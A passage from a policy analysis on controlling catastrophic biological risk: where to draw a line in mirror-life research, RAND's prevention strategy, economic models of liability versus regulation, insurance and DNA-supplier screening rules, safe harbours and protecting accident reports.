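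Zhu's laboratory is trying to build a mirror ribosome, and the article declares competing interests, but his account of the medical benefits is still a serious objection to a broad ban. Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. That is true, but it does not answer his case for a mirror ribosome, which a drug company could use in a test tube without making a cell.

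His checkpoint is less convincing. He compares a ban on mirror research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, but engineers could learn from electrical accidents and repair the system. The time left after his checkpoint would also depend on other laboratories' progress. If they had finished the mirror ribosome and many other components by then, the first ordinary cell would provide much of the remaining knowledge needed to build a mirror one. Governments that had not yet agreed on the danger might then have only a few years to negotiate rules.

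Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, look for a position between Zhu's and a general halt. Two of the five authors also signed the 2024 warning. The group wants research to stop at easily recognised barriers until scientists and the public have reconsidered the risks and benefits. They discuss five candidate barriers.

| Research would stop before anyone made | How well the barrier would work |
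|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | It would keep mirror life distant but sacrifice useful research on ordinary proteins |
| A mirror ribosome | Everyone could tell when a scientist had crossed it, and most other mirror research could continue |
| A membrane or cell wall around mirror machinery | It is clear, but so close to a mirror cell that research might be hard to stop afterwards |
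| A mirror cell that could reproduce in the laboratory | It is clear, but scientists would have little reason to go so far and then stop |
| A mirror cell that could live outside the laboratory | It relies on the kind of safeguard that Adamala and colleagues expect someone could remove |

Evans and colleagues suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, though they do not formally call for any one line. Their model is the distinction in human gene editing between changes to one patient and changes that descendants inherit. They say this line has held for 50 years, but the Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed it when he implanted edited embryos in women, as Charo reminded the National Academies workshop. A rule that nearly everyone obeys can still work well for gene editing, but with mirror life one violation could be enough, because one optimistic laboratory can create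 the organism even if all the others hold back.

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a letter by a RAND scientist, makes a related criticism. It argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long and expensive basic research themselves, so legitimate scientists should not do it for them. A pause for discussion would not be enough if published research had already left little work to do. The letter therefore calls for leaving so much of the work undone that such people could not finish it, even if this meant giving up some medical benefits.

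This is a good argument for stopping before the mirror ribosome, but it has no obvious limit, because nearly all biochemistry contributes something to the knowledge needed for a mirror cell, as Evans and colleagues point out. A step belongs inside the gap if it would save an attacker a lot of work and if scientists can get most of its benefits another way. By that test, short mirror proteins should remain legal, because they bring an attacker little closer and patients may need them. The ribosome is harder to judge. Oehm says that nobody can make even an ordinary synthetic ribosome efficient enough for a cell, so pausing the mirror version now would delay drugs that are already years away.

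The National Academies workshop did not settle the question, and its summary is explicitly not a consensus. One participant thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could lead to a self-copying set of molecules that someone could put inside a membrane. Others emphasised the technical obstacles that would remain, and one thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

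UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though it cannot enforce one. Charo also warned that a moratorium without clear conditions for ending it is really a prohibition. This is a minor concern for mirror bacteria, which have few foreseeable benefits. But a pause on mirror ribosomes should include a review date and a list of the evidence that would change the decision, such as better data on immune responses.

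### RAND's strategy

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, sets out a plan for the US government to keep anyone, anywhere, from making a mirror organism. It starts from the premise that the scientific warning is serious enough to act on. It describes three kinds of people who might try to make one: those who reject the evidence of danger, those who think they can control the danger, and those who want a weapon.

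Kalra and colleagues reject rules that respond to harm, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They also think adaptive rules like those Zhu favours offer little protection, because there are few reliable early warnings. If a university announced a mirror ribosome, the warning would be unmistakable, but a secret programme would not announce one. Zhu's checkpoint has the same weakness, so laws would have to be ready before the warning came. The strategy therefore recommends starting on legislation and treaties now, while scientists build international trust.

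Secrecy would fail, in their view, because the materials are available worldwide and many countries have the relevant skills. If the United States hid its research, other countries could still do their own, and they might conclude that it was building a weapon. This is a strong argument for openness about risks, intentions and the purpose of each project, but a weaker one for publishing every method. The main obstacles to making a mirror cell today are lack of money and missing knowledge, and a detailed protocol could supply some of that knowledge. Governments could let foreign scientists inspect a project and still ask journals to withhold a few technical steps.

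The strategy's first task is to reach an understanding with other scientific powers, above all China. Kalra and colleagues fear that an agreement among American allies alone would provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Encouragingly, Chinese scientists signed the 2024 warning, and the president of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute is one of four co-chairs of the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is drafting recommendations. But these are contacts between experts and do not commit either government.

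An agreement between the United States and China would cover many of the very few organisations that could currently combine the half a billion dollars and the expertise needed to create a mirror bacterium. It would not be enough if materials are available worldwide, because a laboratory elsewhere could buy the same chemicals with private funding. The agreement would also become less valuable as the work became cheaper, so it needs to come early and should limit the most important preparatory research as well as the final step. Kalra and colleagues plan a second line of effort to extend restraint to other countries and scientists, using monitoring, verification and measures that reduce the incentive to try.

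The worldwide supply of materials causes the most trouble for verification. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but finding mirror molecules in a laboratory would prove little because they have legitimate uses. Inspectors would have to examine what a programme was assembling, whom it employed and how it spent its money. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible new way to detect mirror life. It might help to investigate a suspected violation, but it would be much less useful for preventing one because a mirror organism would have to exist before it could be detected.

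One recommendation is that the United States should commit not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. It would give up no protection by making this commitment, because releasing a mirror bacterium in retaliation would endanger the country that released it. If a rival's programme had a 10% chance of causing a release, an American programme with an independent 10% chance would raise the chance of at least one release to 19% and leave the rival's bacteria as dangerous as before. The Americans might learn something about defences, but Adamala and colleagues think scientists can study those with harmless mirror molecules.

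A promise of restraint would reassure a rival that feared an American weapon, but it would have less effect on a government that wanted its own weapon and believed it could control one. Joint experiments on immune responses might change that government's mind, and it would be more likely to accept the results if its own scientists had helped produce them.

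## Combining liability with access controls

Controls on mirror bacteria need to take effect before anyone makes one. For most other research, a government can both hold laboratories liable for harm and restrict what they can obtain. Using both controls is worthwhile only if each corrects a weakness in the other.

### A minimum for everyone, and more from those who can pay

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) worked out when that happens. The model can be applied to laboratories, some of which could cause much more harm than others. Each laboratory knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one rule for all. A rule that suits the average laboratory makes the safest ones spend too much on care and lets the most dangerous spend too little.

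Liability lets each laboratory adjust its care to its own risk, but the incentive weakens if the laboratory could not pay or might escape a lawsuit. A laboratory with assets A and a chance q of being sued chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(H, A),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and min(H, A) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller.

If both controls apply, a laboratory spends on care either the amount the rule requires or the amount liability would lead it to choose, whichever is larger. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would without liability, because liability will lead the most dangerous laboratories to exceed it. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and a rule without liability should require $86 of care.

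| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best minimum if liability also applies | Who spends more because of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those who could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86 | Everyone |

In the last row, liability adds nothing because it would not make anyone spend more than the rule requires. The pathogen laboratory from earlier sections, with $1 billion in assets and a possible $1 trillion of harm, is a far more extreme case. If it had an even chance of being sued, it would expect to pay 0.05% of the harm. Once a rule required proper containment, the threat of damages would not make the laboratory do more. Liability could still improve its handling of smaller accidents, such as an outbreak that cost $20 million before health officials contained it.

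Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that the injurers do not. A health agency might have such knowledge after reading accident reports from many laboratories. In a version of the example where injurers underestimate the harm by $10,000, the best minimum rises from $70 to $81.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; journal version 1990), Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen found a weakness in negligence liability that exists even if the injurer can pay for all the harm. A laboratory has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand. They give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology for which the court's standard is hard to predict.

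Extra care makes an accident less likely and also makes a court less likely to find the laboratory at fault. If the laboratory is fairly sure what the court will demand, it may spend slightly too much on care to be safe. If it is very unsure, it may spend too little, because a little more care hardly changes its chances in court.

In the earlier study, the best amount to spend on care was $2 million. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a court would accept $1 million and a one-third chance that it would demand $4 million. The average of those demands is $2 million, which is exactly right. But if the laboratory spends $1 million, the expected harm is $5 million and it has a one-third chance of having to pay for that harm, so its expected total cost, including care, is about $2.7 million. Spending $2 million would raise that total to $3 million, so the laboratory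 spends $1 million.

A rule requiring $2 million of care would fix this, as long as the more lenient courts then accepted $2 million. If the laboratory instead concluded from the rule that every court would demand $4 million, it would spend $4 million, which is too much. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how a rule changes these expectations. In their model, a rule makes injurers expect stricter courts, so the best minimum is again below the best level of care. A rule makes things worse if injurers were already too cautious.

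### Which assumptions fail

| Assumption | Where it appears | Why it fails for irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The injurer can pay | Kolstad and colleagues | A pandemic could cost a thousand times a laboratory's assets |
| Victims always sue | Kolstad and colleagues | They may not know which laboratory to sue, and the worst disasters could stop the courts from working |
| Injurers know how much harm they could cause | Shavell's basic model | The laboratories most likely to go ahead are those that underestimate the danger |
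| Everyone obeys the rule | Both | A single violation may be enough to cause a catastrophe |
| Only the average cost matters | Both | It ignores the value of waiting to learn more |

Shavell says that imperfect enforcement would not change his analysis in any essential way. That is reasonable for accidents that happen often, where a few violations raise the average cost slightly, but not for a harm that can happen only once.

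In both models, the best rule is more lenient when liability is also in force. For containment against a pandemic, regulators should instead set the rule as if nobody could sue. They should rely on liability to improve on the rules only for accidents whose damages laboratories can pay.

### Proof of cover before delivery

One way to combine liability with access controls is to let suppliers release dangerous material only to laboratories that have insurance or have posted a bond, which is money the laboratory forfeits if it causes harm. This is hypothetical for biology, but American law does something similar with fuel. A 2005 law lets the EPA, the US environmental regulator, prohibit deliveries to an underground tank if its owner cannot prove that they could pay for a leak. The owner normally gets up to 30 days to fix the problem before officials attach a red tag to the tank. Under guidance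 from 2012, anyone who then made or accepted a delivery could face a fine of up to $16,000 a day.

A version for laboratories could work as follows:

1. A regulator lists the materials and sets the minimum cover for each.
2. An insurer inspects the laboratory and records its policy in a central register.
3. The supplier checks the register before it ships anything on the list.
4. If the policy lapses, the insurer updates the register and deliveries stop.
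5. A supplier that ships anyway pays a fine.

The insurer does most of the monitoring, and the laboratory pays for it through its premium. After an accident, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit, and the victims or the public bear any harm beyond that.

The best evidence comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell. Large drillers' violations of water-protection rules barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Part of the improvement came from the worst small drillers leaving the market, so larger and more careful firms produced more of the oil.

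This suggests that compulsory insurance would make small laboratories more careful about ordinary accidents, or drive out the worst laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about pandemics, because no insurer could cover the full cost of one. Sealing an old well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, which an insurer can easily cover in full.

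Small laboratories would also pay more for each order. If an inspection cost $20,000, a university that bought 1,000 listed items a year would pay $20 for each, but a start-up that bought 20 would pay $1,000. A bond could be even harder for the start-up, because it would tie up money needed for research. Several small laboratories could share a policy, though each would then need a reason to be careful itself rather than rely on the others. The fuel law lets officials delay a ban for up to 180 days if a rural filling station is the only one selling that type of fuel within 30 miles. The only laboratory able to test for a disease in its region would have a similar claim to an exception.

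Laboratories could evade the rule by moving the risk to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning American wells often pass to firms with lower revenue, and that wells are less likely to be sealed after a transfer. Similarly, an insured university could order a pathogen and hand it to an uninsured spin-off company. The rule would therefore have to apply to every later transfer as well as the first sale. Even then, it would not stop an attacker who could afford a policy, so suppliers would still have to check who their customers were and what they wanted.

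### Making suppliers pay for skipped checks

The law could also hold suppliers liable when they skip a required check and the customer then causes harm. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American engineering-biology consortium, lists liability for harm from synthetic DNA among the questions policymakers still had to settle. California has since settled part of this question with a law signed on 30 September 2026, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). It bars companies from selling synthetic DNA or synthesizers in the state unless they follow the White House's 2024 screening framework. A violation can cost up to $5,000 a day, but only the state's Attorney General can sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, says the bill gives private parties no right to sue.

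The bill in the U.S. Senate would also penalise suppliers only for skipping the check, not for any harm that followed. A special rule making DNA suppliers liable for that harm therefore remains hypothetical. Victims could bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the California law might help them. It declares that suppliers "must take due care", and the legal publication Lawfare notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

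A rule would require suppliers to keep records of their checks. If investigators traced an attack to a supplier's DNA and the records were missing, the court would presume that a proper check would have stopped the order. Without that presumption, the supplier could argue that the attacker would have bought the DNA from a competitor that did not screen.

The rule would have the least effect on small suppliers. At the rates used earlier for synthesis screening, a supplier with 10,000 orders a year would receive one dangerous order every ten years and spend about $5,000 a year reviewing flagged orders. Suppose one dangerous order in 1,000 led to a disaster that investigators could trace. If the supplier had $50 million in assets, skipping the checks would add about $4,750 a year to its expected liability, slightly less than the $5,000 it would save. A supplier with a million orders a year and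 $5 billion in assets would save $500,000 a year but add about $47.5 million a year to its expected liability.

Fines for skipping a check deter a small supplier better than liability does, because they can be imposed before a disaster happens. A full year of violations in California could cost a supplier $1.8 million, so even a 10% chance of being caught would make screening worthwhile. But fines only work if violations are detected. California relies on companies to follow the framework and publish a statement that they do, while the Senate bill would add surprise tests. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier says the industry currently relies largely on trust and asks for real consequences for companies that ignore the standards.

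Supplier liability could hurt small laboratories even if they are never sued, because a supplier that feared ruin might refuse an independent researcher's order instead of paying someone to investigate it. Suppliers could also avoid the liability by selling risky sequences through a subsidiary with few assets, or by requiring customers to cover any damages by contract.

One AI proposal tries to prevent such contracts. Tsalidis (2026) drafted the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill to enact the Future of Life Institute's call for strict liability for the most advanced AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says the bill would void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability and would give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue.

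### Protection for those who meet a standard

A safe harbour shields those who meet a stated standard from some or all liability, which rewards them for accepting checks. The US Supreme Court has held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration can shield a manufacturer from lawsuits over a medical device, but not over a drug.

In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold suggested that Congress could make AI developers strictly liable if someone steals a model's weights, but let them apply for a safe harbour. Arnold warned that liability limited to theft might encourage developers to publish the weights, since published weights cannot be stolen. A safe harbour for DNA suppliers or pathogen laboratories is hypothetical, and neither the California law nor the Senate bill contains one.

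*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) explains when a regulator's approval should protect a firm from lawsuits. Courts sometimes blame a firm whose work was safe, and fear of this can stop firms from doing things that benefit everyone. A regulator who assesses the work in advance can reduce that fear. If the regulator never approves a dangerous firm by mistake, approval should block lawsuits completely. If it sometimes does, complete protection is right only when the activity is worth having even from a dangerous firm that takes no precautions. Otherwise, approval should reduce the damages a firm must pay but not eliminate them.

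By that test, complete protection from liability might suit routine vaccine work, but it would not suit experiments that make flu more transmissible. One dangerous laboratory that the regulator wrongly approved could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by all the others. Schwartzstein and Shleifer do not consider injurers who cannot pay. Whether to protect laboratories matters less for a pandemic, because a laboratory that could pay only a thousandth of the damages would have little to fear from liability even without protection.

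The usual objection to a safe harbour is that it protects careless people who hold a certificate. This could happen with the study that has $100 million of possible harm. If the standard required only $1 million of care and gave complete protection from liability, a laboratory would spend $1 million and stop, although spending $2 million would be better for society. Shavell could recommend a low minimum only because liability would push riskier laboratories to exceed it. A safe harbour that removes liability would need to require the full $2 million in this case.

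A low standard does less harm when compliance gives only partial protection. Under strict liability, the laboratory in this example would still spend $2 million as long as compliance reduced its damages by less than half. Victims would also recover some of their losses. Under complete protection they would get nothing unless the government compensated them, so the public would in effect pay for the safe harbour.

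Standards also go out of date. California's law requires companies to follow the September 2024 framework, and only the state legislature can replace it. The White House has already adopted a stricter policy. If following the old framework brought immunity, a supplier could ignore a new way of disguising dangerous sequences without risking a lawsuit.

A good safe harbour from liability would expire unless officials renewed it, and would not cover a danger that the laboratory knew about and ignored. Verifiers would need to make surprise visits or place disguised orders, because a laboratory that knows the inspection date can prepare for it. If laboratories could choose their own verifier, they would have a reason to choose a lenient one. Small laboratories would find certification expensive, though they would gain more from a predictable rule than a university with its own lawyers would.

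### Accident reports and the fear of lawsuits

All of these arrangements need honest reports of accidents, but a report is also evidence against the laboratory that files it.

Suppose reporting an infection would cost a laboratory $10 million in damages, and an infection it hid would have a 20% chance of being discovered. The laboratory has a financial reason to report only if being caught would cost it more than $50 million. If Weil's punitive damages raised the cost of reporting to $1 billion, being caught would have to cost more than $5 billion, five times what the laboratory in the earlier examples owns.

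*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness reduces the liability of responsible AI developers. This is plausible under negligence, where good records can prove that a company took care. Under strict liability, the same records may only help a claimant prove who caused the harm.

Aviation deals with the conflict by protecting the person who reports. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation staff and removed their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received well over a million reports, which suggests people will admit mistakes if they trust the protection. The total does not show how many accidents the reports prevented. NASA does not regulate pilots, which probably helps.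 The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not stop victims from suing.

Hospitals provide some evidence that admitting mistakes does not always bring more lawsuits. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of that time.

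Neither example fully applies to pathogen research. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who made it because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but if only 20 laboratories work on a virus, the details of an accident may identify the laboratory. Air traffic controllers or other crew may also notice a pilot's error, while a technician may be the only person who knows about a torn glove. A hospital can usually offer to compensate an injured patient, but a laboratory could not make that offer to everyone who caught a new virus.

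Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect, because there are no victims to compensate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how to combine voluntary reports with mandatory ones above a threshold. A laboratory could report a torn glove to a confidential system like NASA's, but would have to report a suspected infection to health officials at once.

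The law could also bar victims from using the report itself in court but let them use the laboratory's ordinary records, so that a laboratory could not keep evidence out of court by putting it in a report. If prompt reporting also halved the damages in the example to $5 million, the penalty for concealment would need to exceed only $25 million. Access controls can impose a penalty that does not depend on the laboratory's wealth. A laboratory that could not pay a $5 billion fine would still have a strong reason to report an infection if hiding it meant nobody would sell it DNA again.
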